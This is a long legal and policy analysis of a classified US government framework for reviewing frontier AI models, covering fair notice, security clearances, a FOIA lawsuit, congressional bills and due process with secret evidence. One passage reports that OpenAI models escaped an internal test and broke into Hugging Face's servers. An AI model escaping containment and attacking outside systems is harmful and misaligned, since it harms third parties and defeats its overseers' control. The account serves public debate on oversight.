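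The Constitution has no exception for classified rules, so a developer could still bring a due process claim. However, courts have accepted fairly limited notice in security cases. John Gilmore, a civil liberties activist, challenged the TSA's airport identification policy because the government wouldn't publish it. In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), the Ninth Circuit read the policy in private and ruled against him, partly because airline staff had told him he had to show identification or accept a closer search.

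Gilmore's case helps the government less than it might seem to. Airline staff could tell him in one sentence how to comply. Officials could tell a developer that the framework covers models above the threshold, but the developer still wouldn't know whether its own model was above it.

### Whether the doctrine covers the threshold

A fair-notice claim would succeed only if the threshold is a rule, crossing it harms the developer, and private disclosure isn't enough notice.

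The threshold is probably a rule. The APA's definition covers agency statements of "general or particular applicability and future effect" that carry out law or policy. The NSA's threshold easily fits this definition because it applies to all models, including ones that don't exist yet. A decision that a particular model has crossed the threshold is closer to what the APA calls an order. The definition includes policies as well as legal requirements, so the threshold could still be a rule even if, as the government could argue, it only sorts models for a voluntary programme.

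The requirement of harm is the hardest to meet. A developer breaks no rule by releasing a covered model without review, so it can't complain that nobody warned it of a violation. Just Security also argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing requirement without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to do so. If this is right, a developer facing a binding threshold could win without arguing about notice, by showing that the agencies had no power to impose the threshold.

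Critics think developers already face consequences for refusing. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that companies have no room to refuse once the White House decides a model is a security risk (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). In July, the head of export controls told Congress that he had tools to deal with companies that ignored the process in the June order.

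If the Commerce Department used one of those tools to send a developer an export letter because it had released a covered model without review, the developer would lose sales for failing to submit a model it had no way of knowing was covered. That would be very similar to the unfairness in the General Electric case. The government would presumably reply that it based the letter on the model's dangers, not on the threshold. No report has described such a letter, so the claim is hypothetical for now.

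If officials privately told a developer the threshold in time, the developer couldn't claim that it lacked fair notice. The APA makes an exception for people with actual notice, and the General Electric court accepted direct contact as a form of notice. A company that learned the threshold only after training its model would have partial notice, because it would have time to decide whether to submit the model but not to design it differently.

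However, the companies at the August briefing may know exactly what the framework says and still not know which models it covers, because it reportedly leaves its key terms undefined.

Private disclosure also doesn't address the Supreme Court's concern about arbitrary enforcement. Arthur Rothrock makes this point in a sworn statement for Protect Democracy's lawsuit (*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, 2026). He runs Legion LegalTech, the software company that lost access to Fable in June. Rothrock notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which reportedly had the same capability, stayed on the market throughout, and says that from outside the sequence looks "indistinguishable from arbitrary action". He accepts that the secret records might show consistent criteria. But a company that knows only what officials told it about its own model can't check whether they treated its competitors the same way.

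### Who saw the framework

Officials didn't always consult only the largest companies. On May 19, two weeks before Trump signed the order, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on the plans, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Reflection is a start-up that develops open models.

In early July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials were negotiating release standards with AI companies. On July 29, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the review process and the meaning of "frontier model" as open questions.

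The White House then invited staff from major technology companies to review the framework on August 4, as Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, also mentioned "a variety of smaller companies", and 高 counted more than ten companies. But Semafor described "a handful" of firms, and a source told Fortune that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Some companies may have come to the White House that day without hearing the details.

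In September, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations. People in the industry told Semafor they worried that such firms wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

Small labs have said very little on the record. Fortune reported that companies working with open models didn't know whether they could submit them, or what would happen if they did, but it didn't name the companies. Advocacy groups have said more. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Public Citizen, wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. They accepted that parts of it might need to stay secret, but argued that sharing it only with the largest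 companies could entrench those companies' models and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its own regulation.

Developers of open models have another reason to want a copy. Officials said at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). A lab that nobody briefed because its models were exempt could later find that they are covered.

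### What a security clearance involves

A developer can read an unclassified framework without a clearance, but its employees need personal clearances to see a classified threshold or score. The company normally also needs a facility clearance, which is official approval for a business to handle classified information.

A company can't apply for a facility clearance by itself. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it and show that the company needs classified information for government work. The company has to be organised under US law, disclose its foreign owners and foreign income, appoint a security officer and get its top executives cleared. It needs further approval to keep classified documents in its own offices.

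The employees normally have to be US citizens. Each one fills in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal history. Investigators check the answers and may interview the applicant's friends and colleagues. An official then decides whether to grant access. The employee also signs a lifelong nondisclosure agreement.

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 set a target for agencies to decide 90% of security clearance applications within 60 days on average. Agencies have often missed it by a wide margin. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most of these cases, took about eight months on average for a top secret clearance in early 2025. It has been working through a backlog since then, so the wait may now be shorter. A company with no clearances also has to find a sponsor and complete the facility clearance process.

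Eight months is longer than the lag between the best closed and open models in hacking, so open models might pass a fixed threshold before a start-up's employees were allowed to read it.

Some routes to a clearance are faster. Agencies can grant an interim clearance while the investigation continues, sometimes within weeks. The Department of Homeland Security also sponsors clearances for people in private companies who help protect critical infrastructure, without requiring a government contract. Officials could presumably do something similar for AI developers, but the June order doesn't mention clearances.

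Giving security clearances to a few people at a lab may not be enough to give the lab fair notice. If its head of security learns the threshold, she can't share it with the uncleared engineers who decide how to train the next model. The lab's lawyers might then have trouble arguing that it lacked notice, even though the engineers who needed the information never got it.

### Asking for a determination

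The government's best reply is that developers don't need to see the threshold, because section 3(b)(i) of the order lets them ask whether a model is covered. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), when it upheld a town's licensing rules for shops that sold drug paraphernalia and noted that a business may be able to clarify a rule by asking officials. A direct answer could be more useful than a published threshold, since the developer wouldn't have to estimate its own score on a secret test. Officials could also give a yes or no without revealing any of the tasks.

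This mostly works for a large lab with cleared staff. OpenAI or Anthropic already knows whom to contact, can submit every major model, and may have people cleared to see the score as well as the answer. The main difficulty for such a lab is that the Federal Register text sets no deadline for a reply, so an answer could arrive after the lab has scheduled a launch.

A start-up without cleared staff can also ask whether its model meets the threshold, but it has to give its most valuable asset to a security agency, possibly on terms it hasn't read. If the answer is no, the start-up may not learn how far below the threshold its model scored, so it can't tell whether a slightly better version needs another test. If the answer is yes because of a faulty task or an unlucky run, it can't find the mistake.

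A foreign-owned firm has a harder time seeing the classified basis for a determination. An American subsidiary can obtain a facility clearance if its parent gives up enough influence, for example by transferring its voting rights to cleared US citizens. A company based abroad can't get one, and foreign nationals can see classified information only in rare cases. The firm could still ask for a determination, but it would be giving its unreleased model to another country's intelligence service. Being from an allied country might not help, since Rothrock points out that the June directive on Fable treated citizens of allies and adversaries alike.

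The reply is weakest for a company that fine-tunes another developer's model, or trains it further for a narrower purpose. The order doesn't define when a modified model counts as a new one. Suppose a security firm downloads an open model, trains it to write exploits and sells online access to the result. The reported framework exempts the original because it is open, but the firm's version is closed and may be much better at hacking. If the firm fine-tunes a closed model instead, the original developer may know that its model is covered but be barred by a nondisclosure agreement from telling the firm.

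Such a firm might also produce a new version every two weeks. It can't realistically ask about each one and wait for a reply, so it needs a general rule about which changes matter. Asking is a reasonable substitute for knowing the threshold when a company releases a few large models a year, but it works poorly for frequent small changes.

### Whether secrecy favours the largest companies

*Declaration of Tom Chavez* (Chavez, 2026), written for Protect Democracy's lawsuit, makes the most detailed argument that secret rules favor established companies. Chavez is a founding partner of super{set}, a San Francisco firm that creates and funds start-ups. He says that the companies that know the rules are by definition the established ones, and that investors will hesitate to fund challengers when they can't read the rules. He doesn't object to strict regulation. His earlier companies operated under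 demanding privacy laws, and some of them existed because published rules had created a problem that customers needed to solve.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) draws the same conclusion from the list of companies that officials briefed. Rothrock calls the result a "two-tier market". He adds that Legion can't find out whether its competitors are trusted partners with early access to models, or how to apply to become one.

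These statements are decent evidence that secrecy makes business decisions harder, but weaker evidence that it protects the big labs from competition. Both men run businesses that build on frontier models rather than compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to train them. Much of the harm they describe came from June's export controls, which preceded the framework. Chavez also mentions that his firm was about to finance two new AI companies and create a third, so the uncertainty hadn't stopped it from investing.

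The framework excludes open and less advanced models, so their developers avoid a review during which, on Fortune's reading, even a company's own staff may have limited access to its model. A lab whose best model is a year behind can tell that it isn't state of the art without seeing a definition. The scheme may give such a lab a small advantage by slowing down the leaders.

Some critics think this advantage is too generous. In an August article that Protect Democracy (2026) attached to its court filing, Mark MacCarthy argued that the review should also apply to open models. If officials agreed, many more small developers would need to know the rules, which would make the case for sharing the framework with them much stronger.

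Secrecy probably does the most damage to a lab that is just behind the leaders and wasn't at the briefing. If it keeps its next model closed, it may face a review under terms it has never seen. If it publishes the weights, it reportedly avoids the review but gives up the easiest way to charge for the model. OpenAI and Anthropic can consult the framework when they make the same choice. Only a few labs are at this disadvantage, but they are the most likely to take customers from the leaders.

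The large companies have an information advantage, but nobody has yet shown that it outweighs the burdens that only they carry. Officials could remove most of that advantage by sending the framework to any developer that asks, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. Smaller labs would then have notice of the framework's terms, even if the public still couldn't read them, and none of the hacking test would be revealed.

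## What the public and Congress can learn

Fair notice protects the companies a rule affects, and officials can give it in private. Public transparency serves everyone else, including voters, legislators, customers, investors and outside researchers, who need information to catch mistakes and favouritism and to make their own decisions about AI. Officials can provide both without publishing the current hacking tasks.

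| Purpose | Who would use the information | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in the test | Outside researchers | An outline of the method, evidence that scores predict real attacks, and retired tasks |
| Detecting favouritism | Journalists, rival companies, Congress | The framework, the criteria for trusted partners, and how officials treated each company |
| Writing laws | Congress and state legislatures | The framework, its legal basis, and how many models officials have designated |
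| Buying or investing | Customers and shareholders | Which models officials may review, for how long, and when they can restrict access |

The case for openness about the method draws on an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. By August 26, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the field learns from such disclosures, and that outside evaluators can't tell whether the government's review tests for the same failure. The comparison supports openness about the method but not the tasks, because OpenAI was describing an attack that was over, while the NSA has to use its test again on the next model.

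Favouritism is harder to check, because officials can apply a neutral rule unevenly. Besides reading the framework, an outsider would have to compare how long each company's review took and which partners officials approved or refused.

Legislators, customers and investors mostly need the general rules. In a letter of August 3, five U.S. senators warned that customers may avoid building American models into important systems if they can't predict when officials will restrict access. As evidence, they noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June directive against Anthropic. That is weak evidence by itself, since share prices move for many reasons, but the worry is reasonable.

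### The request and the lawsuit

Protect Democracy, the nonprofit suing for the framework, sent the same request to four agencies on August 7: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the framework's full text, its legal authority and the names of companies taking part, invited or under consideration. It also asked for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration launched in July under section 2(d) of the order. Protect Democracy cited reporting that President Trump takes a close interest in companies' political donations and raised the concern that money could affect how officials treat AI companies, but offered no evidence that this had happened.

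Protect Democracy didn't send the request to the NSA, where it would probably have failed. The National Security Agency Act of 1959 lets the agency withhold even unclassified information about its functions and activities.

FOIA lets some requesters get faster treatment if the public urgently needs the information. ONCD told Protect Democracy on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". The Treasury and the export control bureau did not answer the group's request for faster treatment within the ten days the law allows, and the science office asked the group to deliver its request another way.

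On September 1, Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order that would have made the agencies release the records or justify withholding them by September 30. GOLD EAGLE relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives legal protections to companies that share information about cyber threats. Those protections were also due to expire on September 30, and Protect Democracy wanted Congress to see the records before deciding whether to extend them.

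The brief supporting the motion, Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), argues that the order classifies "only the benchmarking methodology" and does not contemplate classifying the framework. The complaint, however, treats the thresholds as classified too, and states that Protect Democracy is not asking for them.

The argument from the order's wording is reasonable but not decisive, because officials could still classify the framework under the 2009 order on classification if it met that order's conditions. The White House official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified is better evidence. Protect Democracy also made it harder for the government to justify withholding the whole document by giving up any claim to the thresholds, since officials can black out any sentence that reveals one.

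The science office released 132 pages within two weeks of the suit. Marcus posted screenshots of page after page of redactions. He could learn little from the documents except that Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

According to Bot Mutiny, Protect Democracy then narrowed its request in a joint status report on September 15. It now wanted the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE participation terms that officials had given AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs. It had dropped its request for the names of participating developers, so the public might not learn which companies submit their models even if Protect Democracy wins completely.

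The Information reported that the government later refused to release the records "despite" an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. That agreement may not have been a promise to publish, as "despite" implies. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer on the case, had told Marcus that she expected an agreement on a production schedule. A schedule commits an agency to respond by a certain date, but the agency can still claim that every record is exempt.

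### The refusal and the index

On October 30, ONCD wrote on behalf of all four agencies that they had found 30 records and were withholding every page. It attached a Vaughn index, a list named after a 1973 court case, in which an agency describes each record it withholds and gives its legal grounds. Bot Mutiny's account of the index breaks down as follows:

| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
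|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index arrived 84 days after the request, which is quick by current standards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's FOIA backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Department of Education averaged 171 days to answer a simple request. The lawsuit probably helped, but most people who file requests can't afford to sue.

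The government pointed only to the draft order for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE. That draft includes discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The four agencies apparently found no separate document explaining which law authorises either program, perhaps because officials believe that a voluntary arrangement needs no statute. The index also has no record described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

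One of the 28 messages is a letter from the Commerce Department. It could be the June 26 letter that let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 organisations, because the date fits and that letter reportedly had a list attached. This is a guess, since the index does not name the model or the company.

**Exemption 1** covers properly classified information. In its letter, the government says disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That could be true of a few sentences in the framework, but FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. It is hard to see how publishing the reported statement that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release would damage national security.

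The claim that the partners' names are classified is also odd when applied to the emails. If officials sent the names to AI labs by ordinary email, they either considered them unclassified at the time or broke the rules on handling classified information. They could have classified the names later, but the government would then have to show that it followed the stricter procedure for classifying records that someone has already requested.

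**Exemption 3** covers information that another statute protects. The government relies on the 2015 information-sharing law, which shields "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. A description of a new attack would clearly qualify. A customer list doesn't seem to fit either category, and neither does a framework the government wrote itself, unless parts of it repeat technical information from companies.

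**Exemption 4** covers confidential business information. It fits the messages about trusted partners fairly well, if those messages draw on companies' confidential customer lists. It would not obviously cover the reasons for approving a partner, if the messages contain any.

**Exemption 5** covers privileged communications within the government. The government claims that the records include advice to the president, internal deliberation and legal advice. This claim is strong for the draft order but weaker for the framework, which officials had described as finished and had shown to outside companies. The government might answer that the framework was still a draft, as Fortune (2026) described the document that companies reviewed on August 4.

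The government needs only one valid exemption to withhold a passage, so Protect Democracy would have to defeat all three claimed exemptions to get the full framework. But the agency bears the burden of justifying what it withholds, and a judge considers the refusal afresh and reads the exemptions narrowly, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these exemptions by November 6, and no news outlet has reported one since.

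### The rule against secret law

"Secret law" is a policy that an agency applies to people but refuses to show them. Courts have developed a rule against it under Exemption 5. The deliberative part of that exemption protects the frank advice officials give before a decision, but once the agency has decided, the public is entitled to see its "working law", the rules and interpretations the agency actually uses.

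The Supreme Court made this distinction in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), which concerned memos by National Labor Relations Board lawyers on whether to bring cases against employers and unions. The Board had to release memos that closed a case, because they were final decisions, but it could withhold memos that recommended going ahead, because those were only a step towards a later decision.

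An agency can't withhold a policy that its staff follow just by calling it informal. In *Coastal States Gas Corp. v. Department of Energy* (1980), the department's lawyers had written memos telling auditors how to apply its price rules to oil companies. The department argued that the memos weren't binding, but the D.C. Circuit ordered their release because staff relied on them in practice.

That reasoning would help Protect Democracy if the government argued that a voluntary framework can't be law. Officials presumably use the framework to decide which models to review and which partners to approve, so a judge could well find that it is the agencies' working law for the companies that join.

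A claim that the framework is advice to the president might also fail. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), the government used that argument to try to withhold a presidential directive on foreign aid. Judge Ellen Huvelle ordered its release, partly because officials had distributed it widely within the government as a policy to follow. But she emphasised that the directive was unclassified.

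The rule against secret law does not apply under Exemption 1. FOIA exempts properly classified records whether they contain advice or binding policy, so an agency can lawfully keep its working law classified. Protect Democracy would first have to show that the framework, or part of it, doesn't meet the conditions for classification. Only then would the secret-law argument matter, and it would still have to overcome Exemption 3.

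Officials' public statements can also weaken the government's case for withholding a document under Exemption 1. The New York Times and the American Civil Liberties Union sued for the Justice Department's legal memo on killing an American citizen overseas in a drone strike. A trial judge reluctantly let the government withhold it in 2013. The next year, an appeals court in New York ordered the release of a redacted version, mainly because officials had already explained much of the reasoning in public.

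Protect Democracy can't yet make that argument. The public knows the framework's contents only through leaks, which normally don't count as official disclosure. A private briefing for companies probably doesn't count either, although it is evidence about whether officials treated the document as classified. If a named official described the framework's definitions at a hearing, the government would find it much harder to keep them secret.

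The draft executive order is the only item for which the government doesn't claim a national security exemption, but the secret-law rule is unlikely to help the public obtain it, because a draft isn't a final policy. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel wasn't the FBI's working law, because the FBI had not adopted it as its own policy. The public may therefore read parts of the framework before it learns what legal advice the White House received about it.

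### The coalition letter and the White House's reasons

Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to disclose the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". Americans for Responsible Innovation led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included the Center for American Progress and Common Cause on the left, and the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity on the right. These groups disagree about how strictly the government should regulate AI, so support for publication doesn't depend on wanting more or less regulation.

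The letter calls disclosure an "unequivocal duty" but doesn't cite a law that creates one. As a legal claim, this is too strong, given FOIA's exemptions. The better argument is the practical one that Congress is trying to write rules for frontier AI and can't sensibly build on or replace the administration's system without knowing how it works.

Gold reported that pressure to release the framework had grown since the Hugging Face attack and the release of OpenAI's Astra model. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) states that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. An unnamed official remarked that unclassified documents need not be broadcast, which means the White House is allowed to keep the framework private but gives no reason for doing so.

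The October letter is more specific, but agencies can often waive the grounds it gives for withholding records from a requester. For example, officials could choose to publish internal deliberations. They have not publicly explained what harm they expect from releasing an edited version of the framework.

### What Congress has seen

The order's clause on sharing test results names AI developers and researchers but not Congress. Congress therefore has to rely on its general powers to get information about the benchmark.

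Congress has considerable powers to obtain this information. Members don't need security clearances to see classified information, although their staff do. FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, so the exemptions in the October letter wouldn't justify refusing a committee's request. The National Security Act also requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The NSA is an intelligence agency, but officials could argue that testing commercial software for the benefit of hospitals and banks isn't an intelligence activity.

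Congress's power to get information from agencies rests mostly with committees, which can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and threaten an agency's budget. The Justice Department holds that individual members have no oversight authority of their own, so an agency can treat their letters as ordinary correspondence. Democrats wrote most of the letters about the framework, but in 2026 they were in the minority in both chambers and could not issue subpoenas without Republican votes.

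No committee has publicly confirmed that it has seen the framework. Protect Democracy said in its September complaint that Congress had not seen the rules. It couldn't know about every private briefing, but the senators' letter of August 3 supports the claim. The senators, including Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, asked for basic facts, such as which agencies evaluate models and what legal authority they use. It seems likely that officials had not yet briefed Warner, though he may have wanted public answers to questions he had already asked in private.

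The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The administration could have explained the rules in the reply and put the test details in the annex. On October 6, more than a month after the deadline, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described "a sustained push for answers", which suggests that the replies so far had not satisfied the senators.

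Republicans have also asked for openness, though less directly. Budd's June letter (2026) concerned the testing centre's reports, not the framework. But a Republican committee chair who shared his view of openness could probably get the framework just by asking.

### The bills of 2026

Several proposals would put AI testing or disclosure into law. They differ mainly in whether the government or an outside auditor would examine models, and in whether developers would have to take part.

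| Proposal | Main provisions | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency bill for the largest models | Developers publish information about how they train models | Before Congress in April 2026 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Permanent testing centre, outside audits, three-year override of state rules | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Testing and other duties for large developers | Introduced July 23, 2026, and under deliberation |
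| Lieu's AI "kill switch" bill | Fines of up to $20 million a day | Unveiled July 2026 |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's safety bill | Still in drafting | In progress, September 2026 |

Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) describes the bipartisan April bill. The bill would give the public more information about how companies build their models, but not about how the government evaluates them.

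The June draft, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would do more to change government testing. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would write NIST's testing centre into law. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that the centre would get $100 million a year, partly to oversee an auditing program. A centre with its own statute and money would be harder for the White House to silence, although Congress would still have to require it to publish.

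The two July bills came soon after news of the Hugging Face attack. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology laws, lists the FRONTIER Act as creating a testing requirement. Rep. Lieu's office presented his bill, which also has bipartisan support, as an urgent response to the new cybersecurity risks.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in 2025, would go further than the voluntary framework. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require developers above a defined compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Developers would have less freedom than under the 2026 order, but they could work out for themselves whether the law applied to them.

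By September, none of these bills had become law. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said that only the one from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Senate Majority Leader John Thune had a chance of becoming law before 2027. Thune decides what the Senate votes on, which gives that bill an unusual advantage, but its sponsors were still writing it.

A testing law wouldn't necessarily make the current scheme more open. Congress could require every large developer to submit its models and still let the NSA judge them against a classified threshold. Companies would then have a binding duty based on a rule they couldn't read, which would be worse for them than the voluntary scheme. To avoid this, Congress would also have to give the agencies duties, such as publishing the framework and reporting each year how many models they tested and designated. A short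 amendment to the annual defence bill could do that without settling the larger argument over AI regulation.

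## Hearing and court review when the evidence is classified

Until Congress acts, a developer that thinks the NSA got its model's score wrong would have to go to court. It would argue that officials must show it the evidence and listen to its answer before they make a decision that harms it. Alleged terrorist groups, foreign investors and Chinese technology companies have made the same argument for 25 years. Courts have often made officials hand over unclassified evidence, but almost never classified evidence. These rulings may not help an AI developer much, because a score on a classified test could be the only evidence.

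### The three steps of a due process claim

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process covers companies as well as people. A court first asks whether the claimant has a liberty or property interest that the Constitution protects, and then whether the government has taken it away. If so, the court uses a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the claimant should have had.

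George Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when officials concluded, from medical reports and a questionnaire, that he had recovered. They let him reply in writing but stopped the payments without an oral hearing. The Supreme Court held that this was enough, because he could have a full hearing afterwards. It weighed three things:

1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it.
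3. The government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The first factor would be large for a developer whose launch depended on the score, since a frontier model earns much of its money in its first few months. The second could be large too, because a model just below the cut-off can have almost a one-in-three chance of qualifying by luck. On the third, the government would point to the software flaws and NSA techniques in the test.

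Both the government and the developer could cite *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The Court thought an oral hearing would add little to routine reports from medical specialists, and the government would presumably compare a benchmark score to those reports. The developer could reply that Eldridge had a right to see his file, and that officials told him their tentative conclusion and summarised the evidence before they stopped paying his disability benefits.

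One safeguard would be to retest the model on new tasks. This would reduce the risk of a mistake without revealing any tasks to the developer, and would require only computing and staff time. A developer would therefore have a better argument under *Mathews* for a retest than for access to the test.

### What a developer could lose

A developer owns its model, so a legal ban on selling it would restrict the use of its property. But a designation under the June order doesn't ban anything, so a property claim against the designation alone is hard to bring.

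The alternative is a liberty claim based on reputation. Courts require "stigma-plus", meaning damage to reputation plus some further loss. That loss occurs either when the government takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts, or when the stigma is so bad that it largely shuts the company out of its business.

The result can depend on which kind of loss a company argues, as two decisions from August 2026 show. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and DJI, which makes drones, had both challenged their place on the Pentagon's public list of "Chinese military companies", which can't receive certain federal contracts, grants and loans. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the D.C. Circuit held that losing the right to compete for contracts was enough, even though Hesai hadn't named a contract it wanted. Four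 days earlier, in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the same court had rejected DJI's due process claim. DJI had argued only that the label shut it out of its business, but it was still the market leader. It had lost a large American contractor and another major client, and several states had stopped their agencies from using its drones, but the court found that these losses fell "well short" of shutting it out.

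A large AI developer would probably fail for the same reason as DJI. A start-up that sold a single hacking model to government agencies might do better. The D.C. Circuit once ruled for a dairy company that did almost all its business with the government, after officials decided it lacked integrity.

The stigma from a covered designation is also doubtful. The government doesn't publish designations, and customers may take "covered" as a sign that a model is one of the best. But if Congress or an agency barred federal purchases of covered models, developers could make Hesai's argument. A foreign lab might be unable to make even that argument, because foreign organisations without property or a presence in the United States generally have no due process rights.

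### Designations that rest on secret evidence

The leading case is *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001). The State Department had designated two Iranian opposition groups as one foreign terrorist organisation, which froze their American funds and made it a crime to support them. The statute allowed the department to use classified evidence and didn't require it to warn the groups. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had followed the statute but violated due process. Once the department had tentatively decided to designate a group, it had to notify the group, disclose the unclassified evidence but not the classified evidence, and accept a written reply. It could delay these steps only if it gave a specific reason. The court left the designation in place while the department corrected its procedure.

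The Treasury froze the assets of an Oregon charity and later designated it as a supporter of terrorism, without telling it all the reasons in time for it to answer them. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit allowed the Treasury to rely on classified evidence but said the department should have tried to reduce the unfairness, for example by giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the file. The charity still lost because the court decided that the violations were harmless, since a proper procedure wouldn't have changed the result.

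*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is closer to the AI scheme because it also involved a voluntary review. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the Navy used. It didn't seek clearance before the purchase from CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments, and President Obama ordered it to sell the projects. The government argued that Ralls had taken this risk by skipping the review, but the D.C. Circuit held that skipping a voluntary review didn't waive the company's due process rights. Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and to rebut it. A developer that released a model without asking the NSA about it could make the same argument if officials then restricted the model.

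Chinese companies have had mixed results challenging the Pentagon's lists in court. In January 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on an earlier list, which would have barred Americans from buying its shares. The Pentagon's reasons included Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and an award its founder had received from the Chinese government. In March a federal judge blocked the listing because he found this evidence too weak, and the Pentagon removed Xiaomi in May. The judge relied on the APA, which lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions, so he didn't need to decide the due process claim.

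Hesai won on procedure. The Pentagon had withdrawn its first listing in October 2024, while Hesai was suing, and immediately relisted the company for new reasons without giving it a chance to respond. The government argued that a warning might let companies hide their ties to China. Garcia, writing for a unanimous panel, answered that Hesai already knew the Pentagon was interested in it. The same reasoning would apply well to an AI developer that had given the NSA its model. The court also refused to call the violation harmless, since nobody could know what Hesai would have said about evidence it hadn't seen. But it left the listing in place, and the Pentagon had already put Hesai on a new list in June 2026.

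DJI won a narrower point about secrecy. The Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation for finding that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, leaving only the heading. The trial judge upheld that finding without reading the secret version, relying on arguments from the government's lawyers and on other parts of the report. The D.C. Circuit reversed this part of his ruling because a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. The Pentagon can keep a reason entirely secret from DJI, but a judge must then read it.

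A third company, the drug research company WuXi AppTec, has done better so far. On August 7 a trial judge barred the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of the company while the case continues, as 肖 (2026) reported in *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展*.

These cases suggest that a company with a protected interest can usually expect notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply, but seldom the classified file. They also suggest that a procedural win rarely gets a company removed from a list. The Iranian groups and Hesai stayed listed after winning, while Xiaomi was removed after showing that the evidence was weak.

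In all of these cases, the parties could argue about some unclassified evidence, such as news articles about Hesai and DJI. An AI developer might receive only the name of its model, the date of the test and the word "covered". In a 2010 case about one of the Iranian groups, the D.C. Circuit noted that it had never decided whether due process permits a designation that depends critically on classified evidence the target can't see. The court did not answer that question in either August decision, and it is the most important open question for a developer whose score is secret.

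### How a court can use a file the company can't read

Judges have three main ways to deal with a classified file, and they can combine them.

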